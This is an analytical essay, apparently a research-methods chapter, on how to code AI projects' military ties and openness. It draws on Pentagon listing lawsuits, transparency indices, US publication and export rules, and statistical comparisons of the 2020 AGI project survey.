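The fullest public account of the evidence behind a listing concerns DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones. The Pentagon first listed DJI in October 2022 without warning. DJI asked unsuccessfully to be removed, then sued in October 2024. The Pentagon listed it again in January 2025 and gave it a partly redacted report of its reasons. A federal appeals court ruled on that listing on 14 August 2026 in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (opinion by Judge Garcia, 2026).

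The Pentagon alleged that DJI contributed to China's defence industry and knowingly received state help through the military planning system. In the public version of the report, officials redacted all the text under the heading for the first allegation.

The public evidence on the second point was that China's National Development and Reform Commission had recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center. This planning agency sets economic policy and has links to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to a news article cited in the report, DJI was one of 1,636 such centres, which receive tax breaks and cash subsidies.

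DJI didn't dispute the recognition or the agency's military links. Its lawyers argued that the article showed only that DJI was eligible for benefits, and said it had never received any through this scheme. They also said that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status but that the Pentagon hadn't listed them.

The court sided with the Pentagon on the subsidies. It asked only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, a threshold that Garcia calls "not high", and the article met it. The judges also rejected the comparison with Volkswagen and the others, since nothing suggested that the Pentagon had considered those companies. But they found that the lower court was wrong to uphold the claim about the defence industry without reading the secret reasons for it. They sent that question back, so the ruling did not settle the dispute over DJI's listing.

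By then the Pentagon had put DJI on its June 2026 list for additional reasons, including a direct affiliation with the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. That affiliation would be a much closer tie than a subsidy if documents supported it, but the court said it was unclear whether the new reasons had factual support.

Based on the public evidence, I would code DJI "unspecified" and record the Pentagon's allegations separately. A subsidy from an economic planning agency is a tie to the state, and 1,636 centres had the same status. The secret evidence may well be stronger, but outsiders can't assess it. Other public records, such as a PLA award notice, could justify a "yes".

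### Other challenges, including Alibaba's

Two other rulings that August went further in the companies' favour. On 7 August a federal judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company. The judge found all three of the department's reasons for the listing factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The ruling was preliminary, based on WuXi's likelihood of winning the case.

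Hesai won its appeal on 18 August. Garcia also wrote the opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), which held that the Pentagon should have shown the company its unclassified evidence and let it reply before making the decision. DJI had lost a similar claim four days earlier, mainly because its lawyers relied on a different legal argument. The Hesai ruling didn't decide whether the company has military ties, but it should lead the Pentagon to test its evidence against companies' replies before it publishes a list, which would make future entries more reliable.

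Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is the most prominent AI developer to challenge its listing. It sued the US Defense Department in June 2026, arguing that the listing had "no basis in fact or law" and had followed no fair process (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). A spokesperson told a Chinese state newspaper that Alibaba was neither a Chinese military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (Global Times, 2026, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*).

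A coder most needs to know whether any PLA unit has bought cloud services from Alibaba or had its help with a model, and this denial does not address that. A company could supply the PLA in the ordinary course of business and still sincerely deny being part of a strategy. Award notices naming Alibaba, its subsidiaries or its resellers would be better evidence than either the listing or the denial. The PLA's use of a Qwen model that anyone can download would not, by itself, be a tie.

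### Britain, the European Union, Israel and Russia

Military ties are fairly easy to trace in Britain. The government's Find a Tender service publishes notices of larger public contracts, with exceptions for national security, and Companies House gives free access to company accounts and ownership records. Britain also has a freedom of information law, although officials can withhold information if releasing it would harm defence.

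The European Union publishes the names of participants in its research projects. It set up Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, to fund civil applications, and created a separate European Defence Fund for military technology. A Horizon grant is therefore not a military tie but, as with the Human Brain Project's European money, it isn't evidence against one. Defence Fund grants pay for military technology but come from the European Commission, a civilian body, so the coding rules should state whether they count as military ties.

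In Israel, the defence ministry discloses little about its AI contracts, so company announcements and stock exchange filings are often more useful. Many founders of technology companies served in military intelligence units, but most Jewish Israelis must do military service, so a founder's service record is weak evidence of a current military tie.

Military ties are probably harder to trace in Russia than in the other three countries. The government has allowed defence bodies and companies at risk of sanctions to withhold procurement data that others must publish. Fitzgerald and colleagues found two small AGI projects led from Russia, Binary Neurons Network and True Brain Computing, but no information about military ties at either. This is unsurprising, as they searched mainly in English. Chinese sources may provide some leads, since ASPI now records Chinese universities' partnerships with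 Russian research institutions. The Strategist says these partnerships have grown dramatically since 2019.

### Comparing countries

With records this unequal, the country with the most known ties may be the one that publishes the most. Suppose that 40% of AI projects in each of two countries have military ties. If searchers can find three-quarters of the ties in one country but only a quarter in the other, they will report 30% and 10%, and the first country will look three times as militarised as the second.

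Comparisons between countries also depend on how thoroughly each one has been searched. ASPI's analysts have spent years documenting defence laboratories at Chinese universities. If they applied the same criteria to the United States, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would presumably rate high, because it runs Lincoln Laboratory, a large research centre, for the Pentagon. A comparison that takes Chinese ties from a specialised tracker and American ties from a quick web search will exaggerate China's share. One that relies on acknowledgements in English-language papers will probably understate it.

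Spending is also hard to compare. The 2,090 Chinese notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while the Pentagon's four AI agreements of July 2025 had combined ceilings of $800 million. These figures don't show that the four American companies received more than the Chinese suppliers, because a ceiling is the maximum the Pentagon could pay under an agreement, and the Chinese total leaves out secret contracts and notices without a price.

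The fairest approach is to compare the same kind of record in each country, such as contract awards published over the same two years, and to have people who read the local language spend equal time on each country's records. The results should give each country's share of military-linked projects as a range, to account for the "unspecified" projects. If the ranges for two countries overlap, as they almost certainly would for China and the United States at present, the evidence doesn't show which country's share is larger.

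## Measuring openness and finding the rules that restrict it

To test whether military ties make AI projects less open, a researcher has to measure openness separately from those ties, without treating secrecy as a sign of one. The researcher also has to know which restrictions come with military money, because companies keep a lot secret for commercial reasons.

### The 2020 codes and the transparency index

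The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues measured openness by source code alone. It rated a project "yes" if anyone could download some of its AGI-related code, "restricted" if the project offered such code only on request, and "no" otherwise. About half of the 72 projects published code. The rule is quick to apply and works for a one-person project as well as a large company. But it gives a project that releases a little code the same rating as one that releases all of it, and it ignores papers, weights, training data and safety tests.

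The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023, is far more detailed. It gives a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 34 questions about the resources that went into each model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use. The average score was 41.

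| Group | Companies | Average | Some individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 | DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 | Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The latest drop overstates the change in the companies' behaviour, because the researchers also changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them, according to the project's website (2025). Only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

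A developer can score highly even if outsiders cannot use or copy its model. Releasing the weights earns one point and releasing the code earns another, so a company could keep both secret and still score 98. DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights of their models but disclosed little else. The five developers with open weights averaged about 50 and the other eight about 35, but without the three highest-scoring companies, which all sell mainly to businesses, both groups average close to 30.

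One question in the index asks for the five largest government contracts for use of the model, so a company can gain a point by listing its defence contracts. Anyone using the index to compare companies with and without military ties should leave this question out.

The scores also go out of date quickly. This edition covers models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced. A more recent but narrower study by the non-profit Partnership on AI examined how 13 providers document the effects of their models after release. The documentation it examined included usage information and incident reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

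### A simple scale, applied to OpenAI's o3

The survey's codes are too coarse for comparing military-linked projects, and the index suits only developers of large general-purpose models. Scoring each of five items from 0 to 2 would work for both university teams and companies.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | No technical account | A report without the detail needed to repeat the work | A paper with enough detail to repeat the work |
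| Code | None | Part of the code, or code on request | All the code needed to train and run the system |
| Weights | None | Available to approved applicants | Anyone may download them |
| Training data | No description, or only a general one | A list of the main sources and amounts | Anyone may download the data |
| Safety test results | None | Results only | Results, plus what outsiders need to repeat the tests |

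OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, represents the company in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). OpenAI released o3 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card doesn't explain the training in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, so o3 gets 1 for papers. OpenAI released neither the training code nor the weights, and described the data only in general terms, so o3 gets 0 for each of these. The card reports the results of safety tests, including some by outside organisations, but readers can't repeat most of them, so o3 gets 1 for this as well.

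Like the grades for military ties, these scores shouldn't be added into a single total, because o3 and a project that released only its weights would both get 2.

Each score also needs a date and the name of the model. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, which would score 2 for weights. A coder who followed the 2020 survey's rule and judged the company by its most open product would give it a different score from one who judged it by its best model. Any version adapted for a military customer should have its own entry.

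### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

In the United States, the rules on publishing government-funded science start from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Its text, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

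Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency has to classify the work, and it must consider whether to do so before it awards the grant or contract. The aim was to stop officials from using vaguer restrictions. Physics Today reported that the government had used export rules and a 1981 law to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended.

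The protection has gaps. Agencies must periodically review work in progress for possible classification, so a project that starts in the open can become secret. The directive also allows any restriction that Congress has put into law. *Physics Today* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* both described this as a loophole.

NSDD-189 is still in force. A 2008 Pentagon memorandum, reproduced in the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, applied it to research done under contract. In March 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown's guide *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* described the directive as "still-current" but under pressure from concern about China. NSDD-189 is presidential policy rather than a law, so a president could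 withdraw it without asking Congress.

### The rules that can restrict release

Several other rules apply to research that the directive doesn't protect, and a few can also apply to research that it does. Outsiders can seldom see individual decisions, but most of the rules leave some trace.

| Rule | Who decides | When | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research status | The funding agency; for a contract, the contracting officer | Before the award, or while negotiating the contract | Sometimes a statement in the call for proposals |
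| Approval before publication | The contracting officer, who acts for the government | Before each release | The clause, if the contract is public, but seldom a refusal |
| Controlled unclassified information | The agency, under a law, regulation or government-wide policy | In the contract, or when someone creates the information | Sometimes a contract clause |
| Distribution statement | The military office responsible for the document | Before the office distributes the document | The marking on documents cleared for the public |
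| Export controls | The university or company first, then the department that issues licences | Before sharing technology abroad or with a foreign national | Published penalties, but not ordinary licences |
| Patent secrecy order | The Patent Office, at a defence agency's request | After the inventor applies for a patent | Yearly totals |
| Classification | An official with the authority to classify | Before the award or at a later review | Sometimes a demand for security clearances |

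**Approval before publication.** *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause in defence procurement contracts, forbids the contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract to outsiders unless the contracting officer approves the release in writing, the information is already public, or the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. The last exception applies only if the project involves no "covered defense information", which includes controlled technical information.

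The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release and must put a similar requirement in each subcontract, according to the copy on FindLaw. An earlier version had a notice period of 45 days, which drew objections that the Department of Defense recorded in its replies to comments on a 2013 revision. The 2016 clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer, so a long delay can have the same effect as a refusal, and an outsider would see only that no paper appeared.

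**Controlled unclassified information** isn't secret, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows an agency to protect it. The type most relevant to AI is controlled technical information, which has a military or space application. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) gives data sets and source code as examples of technical information. It doesn't mention model weights, but its list isn't exhaustive, so officials could well treat weights the same way.

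The contractor may have to protect information that it produced itself, as well as what the military supplied. A company could therefore build a targeting tool for the Army from public data and be barred from publishing the tool's code. Information that is already lawfully public without restrictions doesn't count as controlled technical information, so a team that wants to stay open has a reason to publish before it takes on military work.

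**Distribution statements.** Military offices mark technical documents with a statement, lettered A to F, that sets who may read them. Anyone may read a document with Statement A. Statement B limits access to government agencies, C to agencies and their contractors, D to the Defense Department and its contractors, and E to the department alone. Under F, readers need permission from the office responsible.

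A paper marked Distribution Statement A has normally been through an official review, so the marking is evidence of a military connection even if the acknowledgements are vague. The marking doesn't show whether the reviewer asked for cuts.

**Export controls** can apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign student or colleague may count as exporting it. Fundamental research is exempt from the main export rules for technology with both civilian and military uses if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to Mayer Brown's guide, a team without this exemption may need a licence to share the technology, depending on what it is, the recipient's nationality and employer, and the intended use. A university that lets a sponsor veto papers may therefore have to check which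 of its students can work on the project.

Export controls on AI models themselves have been unsettled. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a January 2025 rule on advanced chips and the most advanced AI models. The rule covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights. The government later informally rescinded it, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026).

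**Patent secrecy orders.** The Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. Several thousand are in force. Some cover inventions made without government money, so an order doesn't prove a military tie. AI companies avoid these orders if they keep their models as trade secrets and don't apply for patents on them.

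**Classification** is the strictest control, because people without a clearance may not see the information at all. An executive order reproduced in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) allowed officials to classify information only if its disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause damage to the national security". Later orders kept a similar test. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, apart from some nuclear information. They can't classify a company's independently developed model merely because it is powerful, but they can classify a version made for the military.

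### One grant and one prototype agreement

Suppose a professor applies to the Office of Naval Research for a three-year grant to study how software agents plan together. Before making the award, the Navy decides that the work is fundamental research and needs no classification. It also checks the team's foreign collaborators and might object to a co-author at a Chinese military university.

The publication clause is for procurement contracts, so the grant doesn't normally include it. Because the university has accepted no limits on publication, a doctoral student from abroad can usually join without an export licence. The team publishes its paper and code and thanks the Navy in the acknowledgements. If the professor applies for a patent, a defence agency could still ask for a secrecy order, but this is unlikely for a general planning method.

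Either of two small changes could make this project much less open. The Navy might offer recordings from its own drones, marked as controlled information. The team would have to protect them, along with any results that revealed their contents, and that part of the work would no longer count as fundamental research. Or a defence company might hire the professor as a subcontractor. The company would have to pass on the publication clause, and the professor would need approval to publish each paper unless the contracting officer had determined in writing that the work was fundamental research.

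Suppose a start-up signs a prototype agreement to adapt its language model for sorting intelligence reports. This is product development, which the 1985 directive doesn't protect. Because the deal is an other transaction agreement, the standard publication clause doesn't apply automatically, but the Pentagon can negotiate a similar clause, and a small company that wants the work has little reason to resist.

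The military then supplies sample reports marked as controlled information, and the start-up uses them to retrain the model. The new weights may reveal parts of the reports, and the test results show what the model gets wrong, so officials have grounds to control both. If the military later moves the system to a classified network and retrains it on secret reports, it will probably classify the new version. The public may see a press release and the contract's maximum value, but no paper.

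The military rules explain only part of this secrecy. The start-up was already keeping the weights of its original model from competitors, and it might not have published a version made for a bank either. Comparing what it publishes for different customers is a fairer test of the military's effect. If it publishes test results for the versions it adapts for banks and hospitals but not for the military version, military restrictions are the more likely cause.

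### Who owns the code and data

A defence contractor normally keeps ownership of the software and data it produces. The government receives an irrevocable licence, and its scope depends mainly on who paid for the development. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* sets out the standard terms, in force since 1 February 2026, for work that isn't a commercial product.

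| Who paid | Rights the government receives | Sharing outside government |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Restricted rights in software and limited rights in technical data | Only in specified cases, such as emergency repairs |
| The company and the government | Government purpose rights, normally for five years, then unlimited rights | For government purposes only, until the period ends |
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | For any purpose |

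Officials are supposed to apply this test to the smallest separable part of a program, so different parts of one AI system can have different terms. If the start-up built its original model with its own money and a report-sorting module with the Pentagon's, the government would receive narrow rights in the model and unlimited rights in the module. The rules define software to include source code and algorithms but don't mention weights, so a careful contract would state how the parties will treat them.

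These standard terms don't cover every deal. A finished commercial model normally comes with the supplier's usual licence, and the parties to an "other transaction" agreement negotiate their own terms. Under a research grant, the university generally owns the results and the government may use them for its own purposes.

Unlimited rights allow the government to publish code, but they don't oblige it to. The Pentagon wants rights mainly so that it can maintain and change what it buys. In August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring such rights in AI systems. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces the concern to earlier weapons programmes. Government auditors reported in 2006 that the Army and Air Force lacked the technical data rights they needed to support some aircraft and vehicles as they wished. An AI supplier that keeps all the rights could likewise be the only company able to retrain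 its model. Broader rights would let the Pentagon hire a competitor, possibly without making anything public.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon rewrote much of its procurement rulebook in early 2026 to shorten it. According to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*, the changes are technically temporary exceptions, which the Pentagon posts as memoranda without altering the official text. Anyone who looks up a rule in the published regulations may therefore find wording that no longer applies.

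The 2016 wording of the publication clause belongs to a part of the rulebook that the Pentagon revised from 17 February 2026, so a newer contract may be worded differently. The contract is the best source, and Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists the memoranda. More changes are likely because the department asked in February for suggestions for a second round, according to Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *News*.

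The Pentagon also relaxed its plans for checking how contractors protect controlled information. The second phase of a cybersecurity certification scheme, planned for November 2026, would have brought more inspections by outside assessors. In July the Pentagon suspended that step and told officials to rely on companies' self-assessments. Contractors must still protect the same information, so the change doesn't make any AI project more open.

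The rules for universities became stricter, but they mostly concern who takes part in research rather than what researchers may publish. The AAU's summary of research-security measures includes a provision in the defence act for 2025 that bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with organisations on the 1286 list. Congress extended the restrictions in the act for 2026.

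In March 2026 the Pentagon updated the table its officials use to judge the risks of research proposals. Its criteria include certain foreign collaborations and co-authorships, according to Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*. Washburn (2026) adds in *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* that researchers may not use Pentagon money for fundamental research involving equipment from listed organisations.

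The Department of War also ordered a group of universities to audit their foreign collaborations and report by 31 August 2026. The universities had to assess whether these partnerships exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and end the problematic ones to remain eligible for federal research money.

These university measures can reduce the number of papers published, even though none of them gives the Pentagon a general power to approve papers. A professor who has to drop a Chinese co-author, for example, may abandon a joint paper that no official asked to see. Someone comparing publication counts from before and after 2026 could easily conclude that the military had blocked it.

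## Testing whether military ties go with less openness

The rules on publication show how a military customer could restrict an AI project, but not how often that happens. One way to find out is to compare projects with and without military ties. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded whether each of the 72 projects in their 2020 survey had military ties and whether its code was open, so readers can make this comparison using the entries in the survey's appendix.

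### A test on the 2020 survey

Of the 72 projects, 33 had published at least some of their AGI code, five offered it on request and 34 had none.

| | Code published | Code on request | No code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known military tie | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| No known tie | 28 | 3 | 32 | 63 |

The five military-linked projects with published code were ACT-R, CLARION, Leabra, Sigma and Soar. Cyc and LIDA offered code on request, and the two Chinese projects had none. So 56% of the projects with known ties had published code, compared with 44% of the others. People tend to expect the opposite, but the difference is small and the sample is tiny.

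Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. It is like shuffling 72 cards, one for each project, with 33 marked "open", and dealing nine to stand for the military-linked group. About 72% of deals would give a result at least as unusual as the real one (p = 0.72), so the survey provides no evidence of a difference in either direction.

The test doesn't provide good evidence that there is no difference, either. A 95% confidence interval runs from military-linked projects being about 20 percentage points less likely to publish code to 39 points more likely. With the other 63 projects unchanged, the test would have reached the usual 5% threshold for lower openness only if none of the nine military-linked projects had published code. If a military tie halved a project's chance of publishing code, from 44% to 22%, that would happen only about one time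 in ten, so the test would miss this large effect about nine times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 70 projects in each group.

The result also depends on whether code available on request counts as open. If it does, the comparison becomes seven of nine against 31 of 63 (78% against 49%). This difference looks more impressive but could still easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

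The restrictions on Cyc and LIDA don't look military. LIDA asks users to register before they download the code and to buy a licence for commercial use. Cyc had a free open-source version from 2001 to 2017, so its code was open when a 2005 paper described its work on terrorism for the US military. Cyc began to require a licence much later, and Fitzgerald and colleagues think the aim was to attract paying customers.

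A more serious problem is that the researchers relied heavily on project websites and the acknowledgements in papers to find ties, so a project that published very little was less likely to have a known tie and also less likely to have open code. This would make military-linked projects look more open than they are. Almost all of the 63 projects in the comparison group were "unspecified", and any hidden ties among them would make the comparison even less reliable.

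### Comparing universities with universities

The type of institution also distorts the overall figures. Universities tend to publish code, and American universities often take military research money. Military-linked projects could therefore look open simply because most of them are at universities. Statisticians call this confounding and usually correct for it by comparing projects within each type of institution.

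| Projects with published code | Known military tie | No known tie |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or partly academic | 5 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| All others | 0 of 3 | 22 of 54 |

Among the academic projects, those with military ties were again slightly more open, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). Of the 57 projects outside universities, three had military ties, and none of those three had published code. But three projects picked at random from the 57 would all lack published code about 22% of the time.

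Across the two rows, about 5.2 of the nine military-linked projects would have published code if they had done so at the same rates as other projects of their type. The actual number was five, so the apparent lead of military-linked projects disappears after allowing for the type of institution.

The three projects outside universities also provide little evidence about military influence. One is Cyc, and the other two belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Of the three other Chinese projects in the survey, Baidu and Tencent had no open AGI code either, while He4o, a small project on GitHub, did. Chinese institutions' general habits could explain these results just as well as military secrecy.

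A yes-or-no rating can miss differences in openness within a project. The University of Michigan team behind Soar publishes the basic architecture, and its spin-off company sells military applications. The survey records "yes" for Soar's open code, but this doesn't show whether the company has published any of those applications. A military tie might lead a project to keep everything built on its shared core closed, even if the core itself stays open.

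Companies' scores in the 2025 transparency index show no obvious link between military ties and openness. IBM, a long-standing Pentagon supplier, came first. xAI, which had just received a defence award, came joint last with the image company Midjourney, which has no widely known defence contract.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Patent secrecy in the Second World War is a much larger test of what enforced secrecy does. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could issue an earlier version of today's secrecy orders. Inventors could not appeal, and after the law changed in 1941 they risked two years in prison if they disobeyed. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the total at about 11,200 orders, or roughly one for every 25 patents filed during the war. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

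Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and those patents later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. A simple comparison would therefore make secrecy appear to increase an invention's influence. Gross instead compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. Most of the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in early 1945 for only a few months. Gross tested whether the gap in outcomes between secret patents and other patents from the same field and year changed with the filing date.

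Longer secrecy reduced later citations, but only for inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Gross found no such pattern for applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The damage seems to have been mostly temporary, because longer secrecy reduced citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded.

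Companies with a large share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy were also more likely to stop patenting in the same fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Gross can't be certain whether these companies invented less or kept their inventions as trade secrets, though the stronger effect on small companies suggests less invention.

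Products based on secret patents also disappeared from view. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret ones.

Gross found no detectable effect on citations for companies doing wartime research under government contract. These contractors could ask for permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers, so ideas may have continued to circulate among them. That would have helped the contractors without making the work more open to the public.

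This is good evidence that enforced secrecy slows the work that builds on an invention. It is weaker evidence about military ties in AI, because the Patent Office could impose a secrecy order on any inventor, and inventors without a government customer suffered most. Such orders are also much rarer now. The office issued 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015.

AI ideas also spread mainly through papers, code and people changing jobs, so patent citations would miss most of the effect of closing a model. The nearest modern equivalent would be classifying a method that many other researchers needed. If the government later released a batch of such methods on the same day, researchers could repeat Gross's comparison.

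### Government contracts and company papers

Evidence on federal research contracts, however, suggests that they increase publishing. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, matched $5.9 trillion in federal contracts to a panel of 4,520 publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2015. In a 2023 revision of the paper, they estimate that an extra $10 million in research and development contracts led a company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on research and its scientists to publish 3% more papers, but had no effect on patents.

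The government might have given contracts to companies that were expanding their research anyway. To account for this, Belenzon and Cioaca predicted each company's contracts from changes largely outside its control, such as shifts in what the government bought from a whole industry. They also studied the end of the Cold War, when national priorities changed and the government moved contracts from some companies to others.

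Their explanation is that companies invest in science to win because a research contract comes with an unspoken promise of a much larger production contract, often without competition, if they do well. The companies in the sample received an average of $93 million a year in production and other later-stage contracts, compared with $18 million for research and development.

The finding weakens the assumption that government customers make companies publish less, but it has limits. The contracts came from all federal agencies, not just the Defense Department, whose share of the money fell from 86% in 1982 to 62% in 2015. The effect also weakened over time, as the government opened more contracts to competition. *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2025), the published version of the study, gives a lower contract total of $4.2 trillion, so the other estimates may also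 have changed.

The number of papers a company publishes is also an imperfect measure of its openness. If a company does 10% more research but publishes only 3% more papers, a larger share of its work goes unpublished. Belenzon and Cioaca's estimate can't show whether this happened or companies actually became more open.

For AI, the study is most relevant to prototype agreements like those of July 2025, because a company may hope that a successful prototype will lead to larger orders. It is less relevant to sales of finished models. The sample also excludes privately held companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when they received their awards.

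### Open weights in military use

A developer that releases open weights can form closer military ties without becoming less open. Meta let people download the weights of its Llama models, but its usage rules banned military use. In November 2024 it made an exception for American defence and national security agencies and for companies working with them, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The models remained as available to the public as before.

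A few days before Meta announced the exception, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a military tool meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but a developer has no practical way to withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

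The two cases should be coded differently. Military use of weights that anyone can download isn't in itself a tie for the developer, as with Alibaba's Qwen models. Meta's deliberate arrangements with American agencies and contractors are a tie, which a coder should date from November 2024. In both cases Meta had released the weights first, so the military use can't have caused the openness.

Armed forces may also have practical reasons to prefer open models. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024), a paper for the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that open weights would let the Pentagon hire rival companies to maintain or retrain a system, and run the model on its own computers without certifying an outside developer. Dahlgren compares this to the Army's choice of a new aircraft. To get full access to the technical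 data needed for maintenance, the Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper.

Dahlgren calls the evidence for these benefits preliminary and recommends that the Pentagon record where it uses open models. Without such records, outsiders can't tell how often the military uses them. Even if the military prefers to start from open models, it may not share what it makes from them.

A simple count across a few companies could misleadingly suggest that military ties go with openness. Of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, at least five had released the weights of some language model: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SpaceX (through xAI). Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded, had never released the weights of a Claude model. But Anthropic's weights were just as closed while it held a defence contract, and OpenAI and Google also keep the weights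 of their leading models secret.

Reflection, another of the eight, describes itself as a developer of open models. In her July letter to the defence secretary, Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon had chosen the company when it had not yet released a model publicly. At that point Reflection only planned to release open models, so a coder should have given it a 0 for weights.

Competition with China gives some American politicians another reason to support open models. The Republican chairs of two House committees have published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The cybersecurity news site The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs gave Airbnb and DoorDash as examples and said companies liked the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

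The chairs called the trend a security risk. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The ban would limit which weights a defence contractor could use, but not what it could publish. If the government also paid for the American alternatives, security concerns would lead to more open weights.

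### Which came first, secrecy or the contracts?

Leading AI companies publish less about their best models than they used to. For most of the companies that received defence contracts in July 2025, the contracts came after this decline, so they are unlikely to have caused it.

| Developer | Earlier limits on openness | First announced defence award for its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020 and most technical details of GPT-4 in March 2023 | 2025 |
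| Anthropic | Has kept Claude's weights closed since the first public version in March 2023 | 2025, after supplying Claude through Palantir and Amazon from late 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Google began holding back some AI papers in early 2023 | 2025, though Google had much older defence contracts |
| xAI | Released the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024 but kept newer ones closed | 2025 |

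OpenAI's case is the clearest. It first held back a language model in February 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, training data and methods because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI's usage policy still had a general ban on military applications then, which the company removed in January 2024. It is therefore hard to argue that OpenAI became secretive to please a military customer.

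Openness also increased in some ways after the awards. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, weeks after the Pentagon announced their agreement, and xAI released the weights of an older Grok model the same month. The contracts didn't prevent either release, though they probably had little to do with the decisions.

Google is a harder case because its military work began earlier. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and released the language model BERT with its code and weights in 2018. Google was working on Project Maven in both years, so a defence contract elsewhere in the company did not stop its AI researchers from publishing.

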